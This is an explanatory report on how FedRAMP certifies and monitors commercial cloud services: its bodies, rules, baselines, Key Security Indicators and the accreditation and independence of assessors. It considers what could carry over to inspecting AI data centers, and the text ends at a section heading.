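# FedRAMP assessment and monitoring of commercial clouds, and what could carry over to inspecting AI data centers

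## FedRAMP and the parties in it

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's program for checking the security of commercial cloud services that federal agencies use. A cloud service is computing that a company runs in its own data centers and rents out over a network. It can be servers and storage, a platform for building software, or a finished application such as email. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. A company that wants agencies to keep federal data in its service (the provider) has an outside firm test that service (the offering) against common security requirements. If the offering completes the process, FedRAMP certifies it, and the provider must keep supplying evidence to stay certified.

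The program began in 2011 to reduce duplicated work. US law makes each agency responsible for the security of the information systems it uses, including rented ones. Ten agencies that wanted the same email service could therefore each review its security, and the provider would answer much the same questions ten times. Under FedRAMP, the provider and the outside firm assemble the evidence once, in a file called the security package, which every interested agency reads.

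People who study international agreements on AI look at FedRAMP because such an agreement would need outsiders to check what happens inside privately run data centers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the three "hyperscalers" that run many of the largest data centers, already let outside firms test their clouds for FedRAMP, and they regularly supply evidence for years afterward.

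FedRAMP's January 2025 playbook for providers describes how agencies share a package (FedRAMP, 2025). For offerings at the low and middle security levels, FedRAMP keeps the packages in its own repository. An agency applies for 60 days of access to study the evidence. If it approves the service for its own use, its access becomes permanent, because it will need the monthly and annual reports that follow. Contractors who read a package on an agency's behalf sign a nondisclosure agreement. At the highest level, the provider stores the package and controls access to it, and FedRAMP only passes on requests. A cloud built for a single agency gets no FedRAMP certification, since no second agency would reuse the work.

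The best recent estimate is that FedRAMP has about 660 certified offerings. It comes from a July 2026 test in which FedRAMP (2026) wrote to the security contacts of certified offerings to see whether they would answer; 652 offerings responded and 10 failed. The number of companies is smaller because one provider may have several offerings. The program has grown quickly in recent times. In a September 2025 review, FedRAMP (2025) reported that just over 350 services had completed the process in the program's first 13 years, and that around the end of that period a final decision took more than a year and sometimes almost two.

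### What each party decides

The provider decides whether to take part, at which level, and how to meet each requirement. It also picks its assessor, the independent firm that tests the offering at the start and periodically afterward. The assessor reports its findings but cannot certify anything. Most providers choose a firm from FedRAMP's list of recognized assessors. The 2025 playbook also let an agency use its own verification team or another outside firm, if a senior agency official vouched for that team's or firm's independence. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation accredits the recognized firms, judging whether each is competent and independent enough to do this work.

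The FedRAMP office at GSA writes the program's detailed rules, reviews packages, grants certification and lists certified offerings on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace. It can also revoke a certification. The ten offerings that failed the July 2026 drill went into remediation pending revocation because their providers had not answered messages, although no one had alleged a security flaw. For providers that miss the final deadlines of the current rulebook, FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* page lists revocation with public notice and no other punishment. A provider can regain its certification by showing that it now follows the rules. FedRAMP controls a credential for selling to the government and has no general authority over how a company runs its data centers.

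The FedRAMP Board, a group of senior officials from several agencies, sits above the office. GSA announced it in May 2024, in *FedRAMP board launched to support safe, secure use of cloud services* (2024), as the replacement for the Joint Authorization Board. The older board reviewed individual offerings and issued provisional approvals, which made it a bottleneck, and by FedRAMP's account it shut down unexpectedly for nearly a year. The new Board works mostly on policy. Its duties under the U.S. Code's *Title 44 Public Printing and Documents* include overseeing how agencies set and validate requirements for FedRAMP and keeping the process consistent and transparent. In November 2026, for example, it made recommendations on a set of proposed rule changes. Two other groups, a Technical Advisory Group and the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee (FSCAC), only advise. According to its report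 to Congress, FSCAC dates from February 2023 and advises GSA, the Board and the agencies on matters such as how to get agencies to reuse more packages.

Each agency decides whether to use a service. Its authorizing official, a senior officer, reads the package, weighs the remaining risk against the agency's intended use, and signs a letter accepting that risk. The official's staff should then follow the provider's reports and reconsider the decision if the risk increases.

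The last party is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA can order civilian agencies to deal with an urgent threat, but those orders do not bind private cloud companies directly, and an agency cannot patch a server that Amazon or Microsoft operates, so FedRAMP deals with the providers. When CISA issued an emergency directive on flaws in Cisco networking systems in February 2026, FedRAMP notified providers that they had to act. For another directive, in April, FedRAMP described its task on its public notices page as getting every agency the information it needs from cloud services, so that agencies and providers do not all repeat the same inquiry. Under a FedRAMP proposal of April 2026, which Mondaq's *Leveling Up* summarizes, a provider would also have to notify CISA of any incident that affects the confidentiality or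 integrity of federal customer data.

### Certification and authorization to operate

FedRAMP certification and an authorization to operate are separate decisions, though people often confuse them. Certification is a finding that a cloud offering has been through the program's process and that the evidence is available for agencies to use. An authorization to operate is one agency's decision to accept the risk of using that offering for its own purposes. For example, the Department of Agriculture might authorize a certified storage service for crop statistics, while the Department of Justice might look at the same package and refuse to put case files there. Neither decision binds the other agency. According to the playbook, even the first agency to approve a service does not accept risk on behalf of the rest of the government or become responsible for monitoring the provider for other agencies.

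Until 2026 FedRAMP added to the confusion by calling its finding a "FedRAMP authorization". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government took that phrase to mean a "blanket risk acceptance" covering every agency. The statute defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a service has completed the process, so FedRAMP adopted the word "certification". It proposed new labels in January 2026 and changed the Marketplace listings in May. Providers must also supply evidence after certification. This was called "continuous monitoring", a term that had come to mean little more than vulnerability scans, and the 2026 rules call the broader duty "ongoing certification".

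By law, agencies are supposed to presume that a FedRAMP package is adequate for their own review, which gives certification some weight in their decisions and makes reuse more than a courtesy. But in the summer of 2026, Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia said that companies still report repeating parts of the work for individual agencies, and that certified products can stall where an agency lacks the staff to review them. His interview appeared in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*, a piece sponsored by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government. The complaint is an old one, though, and nothing in the program's design rules the problem out, because FedRAMP can give an agency a finished package but can't make the authorizing official read it.

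*VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reported in July that the Department of Veterans Affairs had clarified that a vendor can win a cloud contract without already holding FedRAMP certification. Winning a contract is a separate step from receiving permission to operate with federal data.

### The legal basis

For its first eleven years, FedRAMP operated under a memorandum that the Federal Chief Information Officer issued on 8 December 2011. Congress put the program into law at the end of 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, part of the annual defense authorization act. The Act created the Board and the advisory committee and wrote the presumption of adequacy into statute. Its provisions lapse after five years, on 23 December 2027, unless Congress renews them. In the summer of 2026, Walkinshaw expected reauthorization to come up in 2027. A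 lapse would probably not end FedRAMP, which ran for years on a memorandum alone, but it would remove the statutory basis for the Board and for the presumption that makes agencies take each other's evidence seriously.

The Act directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, to issue new guidance. OMB did so on 25 July 2024 with memorandum M-24-15, which replaced the 2011 memorandum. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* lists the four goals that M-24-15 set. FedRAMP should concentrate on the security features that protect agencies most, enlarge the Marketplace quickly by offering more ways to qualify, automate the intake and reuse of assessments, and avoid pushing commercial companies into building separate clouds just for the government. The last goal matters for any comparison with AI data centers because it steers the program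 toward the same facilities that serve ordinary customers.

### Two routes and four classes

M-24-15 led to a second route to certification, and as of December 2026 the program is moving from the older route to the newer one. The older route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security requirements ("controls"). A Rev5 provider documents how it meets each control in a fixed set, and its assessor tests them. The provider has also normally needed an agency to sponsor it, and as of January 2025 there was no other way to get certified. This was difficult for newcomers, who had to find a willing federal customer before they held the credential that federal customers look for.

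The newer route is 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, piloted at the low and moderate levels, and opened for general use in the summer of 2026. A 20x provider applies to FedRAMP directly, without a sponsor, and shows measured security outcomes backed by evidence that software can read and recheck. FedRAMP's guidance for sponsoring agencies describes a future in which only FedRAMP grants the initial certification. 20x shifts power from agencies to the central office, which decides who enters the catalogue that agencies choose from. Under Rev5, an agency with its own use for the service had to take it on first. Since August 2026, a temporary exception has also let some Rev5 providers apply to FedRAMP directly if they lost their sponsors or had passed an earlier readiness check.

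One rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, now covers both routes. It sorts offerings into classes A to D, which replaced the labels Low, Moderate and High. The old labels describe how much harm a breach would do, and each agency must still assign them to its own systems. Using the same labels for companies' products encouraged people to assume that a product's label always matched that of the agency system using it. The classes correspond only roughly to the old levels.

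| Class | Nearest older level | Harm if security fails | 20x route in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (pilot use) | No equivalent | Open since 3 August |
| B | Low | Limited | Open since 31 August |
| C | Moderate | Serious | Open since 31 August |
| D | High | Severe or catastrophic | Pilot in preparation |

Class C matters most by volume, because Moderate offerings made up nearly 80 percent of the offerings FedRAMP had approved by January 2025. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported on 3 November that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full 20x process at this level. So 20x has a very short record outside its pilots. In October 2026, FedRAMP was still consulting on pilot requirements for Class D, which covers the government's most sensitive unclassified data, such as data in law enforcement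 and health systems. Providers that want to sell at that level still depend on Rev5, which is also the source of almost everything outsiders know about how FedRAMP works on very large clouds.

The main dates of the changeover, from FedRAMP's own pages and, for 7 December, from the law firm summary Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, are these:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | The 2026 rules take effect, and new 20x applications must follow them |
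| 7 December 2026 | Providers must have adopted new rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities |
| 1 January 2027 | Enforcement begins for existing certifications, and new Rev5 applications must follow the 2026 rules |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end, and offerings that do not follow the rules lose certification |
| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least this date, and the 2026 rules expire by then |

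FedRAMP says it will not extend the February 2028 deadline. The end-of-2028 date for existing Rev5 certifications is less firm, because it is a minimum and applies "unless FedRAMP is otherwise directed".

FedRAMP's notice NTC-0020, dated 1 December 2026, may bring the end of Rev5 closer. In its one-line summary, FedRAMP announces "initiatives for closing out all outstanding FedRAMP Rev5 Certifications" during Phase 4 of 20x. Its earlier plan scheduled Phase 4 for October 2026 to March 2027 and left the retirement of Rev5 to the next phase, so work on the closeout seems to be starting sooner than planned. The summary gives no new end date, and it is unclear whether the initiatives will push providers to leave Rev5 before the end of 2028. For now, 11 June 2027 and 31 December 2028 are the dates to plan around, though the second is less certain.

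## Standard security baselines

A FedRAMP baseline is the fixed set of requirements that every offering of a given level or class must meet. Unrelated companies therefore describe their security under the same headings, and assessors test them against the same text. Under Rev5, the requirements are controls from SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue. Under 20x, shorter statements called Key Security Indicators replace most of the controls.

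### From the catalogue to a baseline

NIST wrote its catalogue for organizations of every kind and doesn't expect anyone to adopt all of it. It groups the controls into families, such as access control, incident response and physical protection. Many controls have "enhancements", which add a stricter or more specific requirement to the basic control, and FedRAMP counts each enhancement as a separate control.

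The choice of controls depends on whether the impact level is Low, Moderate or High. A companion NIST publication, SP 800-53B, sets out a starting selection for each level, and FedRAMP adapts these selections to cloud services. The Joint Authorization Board approved the current FedRAMP selections in May 2023, according to FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released!* (2023).

| Level (nearest 2026 class) | Controls in the 2023 baseline | Controls in the 2026 list | Physical and environmental controls in the 2026 list |
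|---|---|---|---|
| Low (B) | 156 | 155 | 10 |
| Moderate (C) | 323 | 322 | 19 |
| High (D) | 410 | 409 | 26 |

The 2023 totals come from FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. The 2026 totals are a count of the controls that FedRAMP (2026) lists in its certification rules. Each list lost one control, CA-5, which required the plan of action and milestones, a document the new rules abolish. The 2023 baselines also had a "Tailored" version for which assessors tested only 66 controls and providers attested to the other 90.

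Each list includes everything in the list below it. For example, in account management, a Class B provider must meet the basic control, which covers creating, reviewing and removing accounts. Class C adds nine enhancements, including logging out inactive users and watching for unusual activity. Class D adds one more, on the conditions under which people may use an account.

The last step is to set the parameters, which is NIST's term for the blanks that many controls leave for the organization to fill in, such as a frequency, a time limit or a list of people. In "scan for vulnerabilities monthly," for example, "monthly" is the value of a parameter.

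### One control from text to test

Vulnerability scanning is control RA-05, which appears in all three lists. NIST's text, which FedRAMP reproduces in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*, requires an organization to scan its systems at a frequency it sets, and again when someone reports a new vulnerability that might affect them. The organization must also analyze the results, fix genuine flaws within deadlines it sets, and share what it learns with people it names. So the control's text alone doesn't establish whether a company scans every night or once a year.

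For most of its history, FedRAMP filled in such blanks itself, and Rev5 providers scanned monthly. Its older wording for RA-05, which FedRAMP quoted when it proposed changes, also required an accredited assessor to scan the operating systems, web applications and databases once a year. If a flaw appeared in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, providers had to fix it by CISA's deadline instead of FedRAMP's.

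The provider then writes down how it meets the control. This description traditionally went in a long document called the system security plan, but under the 2026 rules it becomes an entry in a "Security Decision Record". For example, a provider might write that its scanner checks every server each night, a security team reads the results each morning, and engineers repair critical flaws within 15 days.

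The assessor checks that entry against the running system by looking at the scanner's settings, pulling old reports to check their dates, and interviewing the team. If the scanner's target list leaves out 40 servers, the provider has not done what it wrote in the entry.

FedRAMP's current guidance on the RA-05 control is a single instruction to follow its new vulnerability rules. The control is still in the baseline, but the time limits that bind providers are now elsewhere in the rulebook.

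### Inheritance and shared responsibility

A company that sells payroll software usually rents its servers from a larger cloud. If that cloud is FedRAMP certified, the company "inherits" controls such as the building's visitor log and fire alarms, meaning that its own package refers to the cloud's assessment instead of describing them. A Class C offering gets most of its 19 physical and environmental controls this way. One assessment of a hyperscaler's buildings can support many offerings, and an error in it would affect all of them.

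For many other controls, the work is divided. Amazon Web Services (AWS) may offer encrypted storage, but the payroll company has to switch the encryption on and manage the keys, and the agency that buys the software decides which of its employees may log in. Rev5 providers have recorded this division, known as shared responsibility, in a spreadsheet called the Customer Responsibility Matrix. Under the 2026 rules, a Secure Configuration Guide replaces the spreadsheet, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026). Providers have more freedom in how they write the guide, and FedRAMP intends to work with agencies on standard baselines that separate providers' duties from agencies' duties.

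A company can't inherit security controls from cloud services that the certification doesn't cover. Hyperscalers keep adding services, and a new one may not yet be inside the certified boundary. FedRAMP's guidance for debriefing assessors includes a question about whether an offering relies on services outside that boundary.

The public can now check some of this too, on the FedRAMP Marketplace. In November 2026, FedRAMP (2026) added a description and an availability date for each certified service to the Marketplace pages, along with a tab that lists the outside products an offering depends on, separated into certified and uncertified. An offering can hold certification while using uncertified components, and agencies can use the list to see which components the inherited evidence doesn't cover.

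### Key Security Indicators

A Key Security Indicator is a measurable security outcome that the provider of a 20x offering must show and keep checking. The 2026 rules contain 46, down from 60 in the pilot material, because FedRAMP turned ten into ordinary program rules and folded four into broader indicators. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) warns that the small number can mislead, because more than 150 other rules also apply to providers.

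In FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), for example, "Restricting Network Traffic" requires a provider to persistently review its machines to make sure their settings limit incoming and outgoing traffic. FedRAMP links this one sentence to 13 controls in the NIST catalogue. Another indicator, "Generating Inventories," requires a provider to be able to list everything in its system automatically and in real time, using authoritative sources. The matching Rev5 control, CM-08, requires a documented inventory that the provider periodically reviews and updates. A spreadsheet can satisfy CM-08 when it is finished but be wrong a week later because engineers have replaced half the servers, whereas a query to the cloud's own records returns the current list.

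Persistent validation means software keeps repeating checks of this kind. The provider defines the state it wants, and a program compares it with the actual state, records any difference, and usually sends an alert. For network traffic, one program might search the firewall settings for openings to the whole internet, while another tries to connect from outside.

Under the rules, Class B providers should have at least one automated method for each indicator, Class C providers must have at least two, and Class D providers must have at least four. When a provider applies, its package must show the state of the service as the provider verified it within the previous seven days. For Classes B to D, the package must also include an independent assessment from the previous three months.

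Rev5 evidence is much more static. In an early 2026 proposal for new labels, FedRAMP described Rev5 certification as a point-in-time assessment "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". A measured outcome has a date, and anyone with access can ask for a new measurement. Measurements are also less prone to honest mistakes. A company may sincerely write that all its storage is encrypted, but a program that inspects every disk will find any that is not.

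But the indicators give the provider a lot of discretion. The one on network traffic requires machines to be "appropriately configured" but sets no threshold, so the provider decides what is appropriate and then writes the test for it. A test that omits a forgotten server can pass every night even if that server is misconfigured. Assessors of 20x offerings therefore have to judge whether the tests are adequate, as well as read the results.

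Some indicators can hardly be measured. AWS, writing about an earlier and larger set, listed network restrictions among the indicators that tools can check completely, and noted that others need documents, statements from executives or human judgment. The current set still includes one that requires the provider to persistently review and demonstrate executive support for its security goals. Two automated checks of executive support could probably establish little more than that a meeting took place or that someone signed a document.

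None of the 46 indicators in 20x maps to a control in NIST's physical and environmental family, because FedRAMP designed 20x for software that runs on infrastructure it has already certified. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP described 20x as closed to providers that run their own infrastructure, and recommended Rev5 for those with their own data centers. Evidence about locks, power, cabling and equipment in the hyperscalers' buildings still comes from Rev5, so Rev5 is the more relevant of the two routes for a comparison with AI data centers.

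Perplexity's full Class C certification covers its enterprise product and API, and opened both to GSA and the Department of Agriculture. Will reported the certification in early November 2026. At that time, there were also seven Class A certifications, 12 pilot certifications at Class B (including one for Google's Gemini for Government), and about 14 at Class C (including one for OpenAI's ChatGPT).

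No offering yet had a full Class B certification, and none had a 20x Class D certification, so no certified offering had been assessed against the requirement of four automated methods per indicator. Nearly 100 more products were in the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. The pilots were not a formality, since by September 2025 FedRAMP had approved an initial 12 of 26 submissions at the Low level. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) told holders of pilot certifications to show progress toward the full rules at quarterly meetings or face revocation.

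### Recognition of other security frameworks

Many cloud companies already pay for security audits under private or foreign standards. OMB's 2024 memorandum directed FedRAMP to set criteria for accepting audits under widely recognized standards, and allowed it to treat some of them as a full FedRAMP authorization where appropriate. FedRAMP published its proposal in January 2026 as a request for public comment (RFC), *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks*.

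The argument for it was mostly economic. If an agency wants 500 licenses at $10 a month each, the company takes in $60,000 a year, and FedRAMP estimated that the profit would cover only a fraction of one security engineer's salary. Few companies would go through certification for that, and few agencies would spend tens of thousands of dollars reviewing such a small purchase.

Under the proposal, a company that had passed an audit under any of six frameworks could enter pilot use without a new assessment. The six included SOC 2 Type II, in which an auditor reports on whether a company's security measures worked over a period of time, and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The company would match its audit to 13 Key Security Indicators. Once an agency approved the service, the company would have a year to earn a regular 20x certification.

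In March 2026, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) narrowed the arrangement to the new Class A, starting with SOC 2 Type II alone because agencies already used it more than any other framework for pilots. Commenters had questioned the quality and reliability of SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP acknowledged their concerns but went ahead because Class A allows only pilots with negligible or low risk. It gave companies two years to move on instead of one. It also ruled out using an outside audit to reach the higher classes, stating that "No reciprocity is intended or will be granted".

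The final rules accept SOC 2 Type II, GovRAMP (a similar program for state governments) and earlier FedRAMP assessments if the company completed the assessment within the past 12 months. ISO/IEC 27001 was in the proposal but isn't on the final list. A Class A applicant must also explain how it addresses seven Key Security Indicators, and FedRAMP warns that pointing to the SOC 2 report is "not particularly helpful". So an outside audit gets a company into a pilot, but the company must still meet the baseline later. FedRAMP has not used the memorandum's stronger option, which would let an outside certificate replace the whole process.

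### How far a baseline makes offerings comparable

A common baseline is meant to let an agency compare two certified offerings without starting from scratch. Under Rev5, every Class C package has to address the same 322 controls, so an official who wants to know how two email services close the accounts of departing employees can look in the same place in both packages. But two services can address the same controls and still not be equally well protected.

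An assessment's findings depend partly on the boundary, which the provider draws. If engineers manage a cloud service from the company's ordinary office network and that network lies outside the boundary, the assessor may never test it, even though an intruder there might be able to reach the service. Two companies with identical systems could receive different findings because they drew the boundary differently. In its debriefing questions, FedRAMP asks assessors how they confirmed that the boundary was accurate, whether they found essential components that the provider had left out, and whether the diagram shows every outside system that handles federal data, including corporate networks. The 2026 rules rely less on a single diagram and more on identifying all the relevant resources, but the provider still identifies them.

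The parameters used to set a common minimum, but in June 2026 FedRAMP decided to remove most of the values it had set. FedRAMP gave two main reasons. First, the values came largely from older military and homeland security standards and pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products. Second, almost no provider tried to exceed the values in its security plan, so a company that did something every day would still promise to do it only every 30 days. Providers must now record the values they actually follow. FedRAMP kept a few of its own values. For instance, the strictest version of the rule on data location keeps federal customer data in places under US jurisdiction.

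If companies with very different habits all wrote "30 days", they looked more alike than they were, and agencies should learn more from values that reflect each company's actual practice. But agencies lose a simple guarantee, because a provider can now choose a weak value for many controls. An agency has to notice the weak value and decide whether it matters. The law firm Crowell & Moring says that under the new approach providers largely define and justify their own methods. That works best when agencies read the packages closely, which an understaffed agency may not be able to do. Existing Rev5 offerings do not have to switch until their first independent assessment that begins after 1 January 2027, so for much of 2027 agencies will be comparing packages that use FedRAMP's values with packages that use the companies' own.

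FedRAMP's guide to its classes states that the class labels show "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security". Assurance here means the depth, frequency and quality of the information that a provider commits to sharing. FedRAMP adds that some companies with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. Class C and D providers typically give agencies information that they would never share with private customers.

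FedRAMP overstated the point when its May preview called the classes "unrelated" to security. A Rev5 provider at Class D must address controls on detecting tampering and preventing data leaks that aren't in the Class B list, so Class D does show that someone has checked for more protections. But an agency can't infer that a Class B service lacks those protections, because its provider may have them and not have paid to prove it.

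For this reason, FedRAMP tells agencies to assess how sensitive their own system is before reading the package. It presumes that a Class C package is adequate for most Low and Moderate systems, and for some High ones if the agency adds its own protections. Even within Class C, one provider may answer 322 controls while another reports on 46 indicators. FedRAMP's mapping between the two lists helps an agency compare the providers, but for the physical controls the agency has to read the package of the cloud that the 20x service runs on.

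## Accredited assessors and their independence

An agency official who reads a security package usually hasn't tested the service and may know nothing about the firm that did. The provider chose and paid that firm, so two outside bodies check an assessor before its work counts. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) accredits the firm, and FedRAMP then decides whether to recognize it. In its recognition rules, in force since 4 July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) commits to refusing test results from independent assessors it has not recognized.

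### Accreditation and recognition

A2LA judges firms against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organizations that inspect, which it also uses for forensic examiners and building inspectors. The standard covers problems common to all inspectors, such as training staff, keeping records and resisting pressure from clients. Because it isn't specific to cloud security, A2LA adds a document called R311 with the FedRAMP requirements.

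A new firm first spends at least a year in A2LA's Cybersecurity Inspection Body Program, where it must show it can work to the standard. It also sends a team to a practical test at the company BCR Cyber. The team has four hours to read a shortened security plan, examine a simulated cloud, and find where it fails to meet a set of 20 controls. If the firm does well, A2LA recommends it to FedRAMP, which can still reject the firm. A2LA then reviews each recognized firm every year and fully reassesses it every two years.

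A2LA took over accrediting assessors under a 2013 contract. Before that, FedRAMP's own office and the Joint Authorization Board did it. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, A2LA's examiners have direct access to the people who would do the testing, which the earlier process did not provide.

The 2026 rules keep most of these steps but are less specific in two places:

| Step | Guidance from FedRAMP and A2LA | 2026 recognition rules |
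|---|---|---|
| Time in A2LA's program before recognition | At least one year | Accreditation through the program, with no minimum time |
| Yearly check | Favorable review | Favorable "surveillance assessment" |
| Full reassessment | On site, every two years | At least every two years, with no mention of a site visit |
| Minimum workload | None | Two assessments every two years |

The missing details may make no practical difference, because the rules also hold firms to A2LA's own requirements. FedRAMP's May 2026 preview still described a year in the program and an on-site reassessment. The minimum workload is new, and FedRAMP calls it the only significant change to recognition. The two-year period began in June 2026 at the earliest, so no firm should lose its recognition for inactivity before mid-2028.

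A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, came out on 27 March 2026. Inspection bodies worldwide have three years to move to it from the 2012 edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. During that period, two FedRAMP assessors may hold accreditation under different editions.

### Staff qualifications

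Every assessment needs at least three people: a senior assessor, a junior assessor, and a penetration tester, who tries to break into the system with the provider's permission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Updates 3PAO Standards for Cloud Service Provider Assessments* summarizes the April 2023 standards, which required a senior assessor to have five years of auditing or assessment experience, the CISSP (a widely held security credential), and one other industry certification. Under those standards, FedRAMP would reject work by unqualified staff, and qualified people would have to redo it. The 2026 rules also treat work by unqualified staff as invalid.

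FedRAMP and A2LA began checking assessment reports in October 2023 to see whether assessment teams had completed A2LA's requirements. From then on, a firm could not mix qualified and unqualified people on a team, according to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Requires 3PAO Assessment Teams to Complete A2LA Requirements*.

In a later proposal, FedRAMP reported persistent shortcomings in the quality of assessors' documents and in the accuracy and completeness of their testing. The firms complained about the cost of training junior staff. To address both problems, the proposal would have given penetration testers their own practical exam and required two years of experience, while dropping the certification requirement for junior assessors and cutting annual training from 32 hours to 24. Although cutting training is an odd response to poor reports, the remaining hours would have concentrated on subjects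 that assessors often got wrong, such as boundaries and encryption. The 2026 rules contain no such figures and refer firms to the latest edition of R311.

Technical skill varies widely among recognized firms because neither A2LA nor FedRAMP reviews expertise in much depth, according to FedRAMP's *Finding an Assessor*, a current guide for providers. The guide calls recognition a "minimum bar." A2LA's Ashley Kamauf described a higher aim some years ago, when she told MeriTalk that the goal was for a customer to pick any firm on the list and get the same level of service.

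### Grades of independence

ISO/IEC 17020 grades inspection bodies by how separate they are from the things they inspect, and Type A is the strictest grade. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Australia's accreditation body, NATA, sets out the conditions. A Type A body can't design, supply, own, use or maintain the item it inspects, or a similar competing item. It also can't belong to a company that does, or have ownership or management ties to such a company that could influence the result. A business that sells its own cloud service therefore could not inspect AWS as a Type A body.

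The 2012 edition had two looser grades, Type B for in-house units that inspect only for their parent organization and Type C for bodies with similar ties that also sell inspections to outsiders. FedRAMP accepted only Types A and C, according to its *300-0*, a training course for assessors that predates the 2026 rules. This meant a cloud company's internal inspectors could not certify their employer's product.

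The 2026 edition merges the two looser grades into one, called "Type non-A". A non-A body must keep inspection separate from its other work, and the same person normally can't both build and inspect an item. If R311 simply replaced "Type C" with "non-A", the grade alone would no longer exclude in-house units. FedRAMP would then depend on its separate requirement that an assessor be independent of the provider it assesses.

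The Type A conditions concern ownership, control and involvement with the product. They allow a firm to charge the company it inspects an ordinary fee, so a firm can have the highest grade of independence even if all its income comes from the providers it tests.

### Consulting and advice

Many assessors also sell consulting, such as help preparing for FedRAMP. Under the 2026 rules, a firm that has advised on an offering can't assess it for two years, unless FedRAMP publishes an exception for something like a pilot. The older training course stated the ban without a time limit. Because the ban applies to the offering rather than the provider, a firm could earn consulting fees from one part of a hyperscaler while assessing another.

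During an assessment, an assessor may suggest a clearer way to report results or a technique that improves security, as long as this is unlikely to compromise its objectivity. It may not tell the provider that a particular design will pass. FedRAMP argues that "Collaboration does not weaken independence", provided that assessors keep enough distance to challenge the provider and report disagreements plainly. These limits are hard to enforce because much of the advice comes up in conversation between engineers.

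A similar conflict can arise when a provider runs its compliance checks on a tool that the assessor built, because the assessor is then partly assessing its own product. MeriTalk's *A2LA Updates FedRAMP Requirements Policy* describes an earlier version of R311 under which a firm using its own tools had to explain in writing how it would stay impartial, and A2LA and FedRAMP reviewed the explanation.

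### The declaration of foreign interests

Section 3612 of the FedRAMP Authorization Act requires assessors to give GSA information every year about any foreign interest in their firm, or foreign influence or control over it. If foreign ownership or control changes, the firm must send an update within 48 hours. GSA can also require a representative of the firm to certify that the information is accurate and complete, according to the text that FedRAMP reproduces. A2LA collects the yearly declaration when a firm's regular assessment comes up.

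Section 3612 requires assessors to disclose foreign ownership but does not ban it. Another part of the law, published on GovInfo, requires GSA to regularly review these declarations and the cost of assessors' services with the FedRAMP Board. A firm with a foreign parent could therefore keep its recognition if the officials who read its declaration saw no problem. Section 3612 does not require assessors to disclose commercial ties, such as the share of their income that comes from one provider.

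### Penalties for poor work

The training course describes FedRAMP's three levels of response. For minor faults, such as incomplete testing, FedRAMP calls the firm to a meeting (a "consultation"). The firm then has 10 business days to submit a plan for fixing the causes. FedRAMP records the plan and shares it with A2LA.

FedRAMP places a firm with repeated faults in "remediation". It puts a public label next to the firm's name on the Marketplace and informs the affected provider and, where a full package is involved, the agency's authorizing official. It also stops accepting new work from the firm until FedRAMP's director approves a formal plan. This hold covers all of the firm's assessments, so a provider with a sound assessment can be delayed by mistakes the firm made for another provider.

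FedRAMP revokes a firm's recognition and removes it from the Marketplace for severe failures or if the firm doesn't complete its plan. Under the older procedure, the firm had to perform well in A2LA's program for another year before it could reapply. The 2026 rules require the firm to meet A2LA's conditions for re-entry, and after a second revocation it can never return. A firm also loses recognition immediately if its accreditation lapses. If A2LA finds faults in its own checks, the firm has 75 days to correct them before FedRAMP marks it as in remediation.

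It is hard to establish how often FedRAMP uses these penalties. Its rules, training course and guide for providers name no firm that has received one. In the guide, FedRAMP tells providers to find out how many corrective actions a prospective assessor has had and to look for the remediation label, but the label disappears when the problem is fixed, so it is a poor record of past penalties. There is better evidence of faulty work than of penalties for it, since FedRAMP acknowledged that providers' packages had needed multiple resubmissions.

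### The size of the market

FedRAMP lists recognized assessors on the Marketplace, but its guidance gives no total. The MeriTalk article on A2LA reported 19 accredited firms and three pending. It was published while older assessors were still moving to A2LA's system, so its figures can't be used to estimate the number in 2026.

More recent information about the largest firms comes from the firms themselves. Shnider (2026), a Coalfire executive, used Marketplace data in *RAMPCon Insights* to claim that Coalfire was associated with 5,950 of 11,738 reuses of FedRAMP packages (50.7 percent), more than the next two assessors combined. Schellman (2026) announced in April that it was the first assessor to reach 200 offerings.

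These figures measure different things. Coalfire's share is large partly because agencies and other providers reuse some packages far more than others. One popular cloud platform can add hundreds of reuses. Schellman's 200 would be 36 percent of the 557 certified services that FedRAMP displayed in June 2026, or 30 percent of the roughly 660 offerings in the July inbox test. But some of the 200 may no longer be certified or may have changed assessors, so Schellman's current share could be lower. FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures publicly in July 2026, so Coalfire's share is hard to update.

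Even with these caveats, a few firms clearly do a large share of the assessments. This could make the penalties less credible. If FedRAMP put Coalfire in remediation, it would have to stop accepting new assessments for many providers at once, and it might hesitate to do that over anything short of a scandal.

### The argument about who pays

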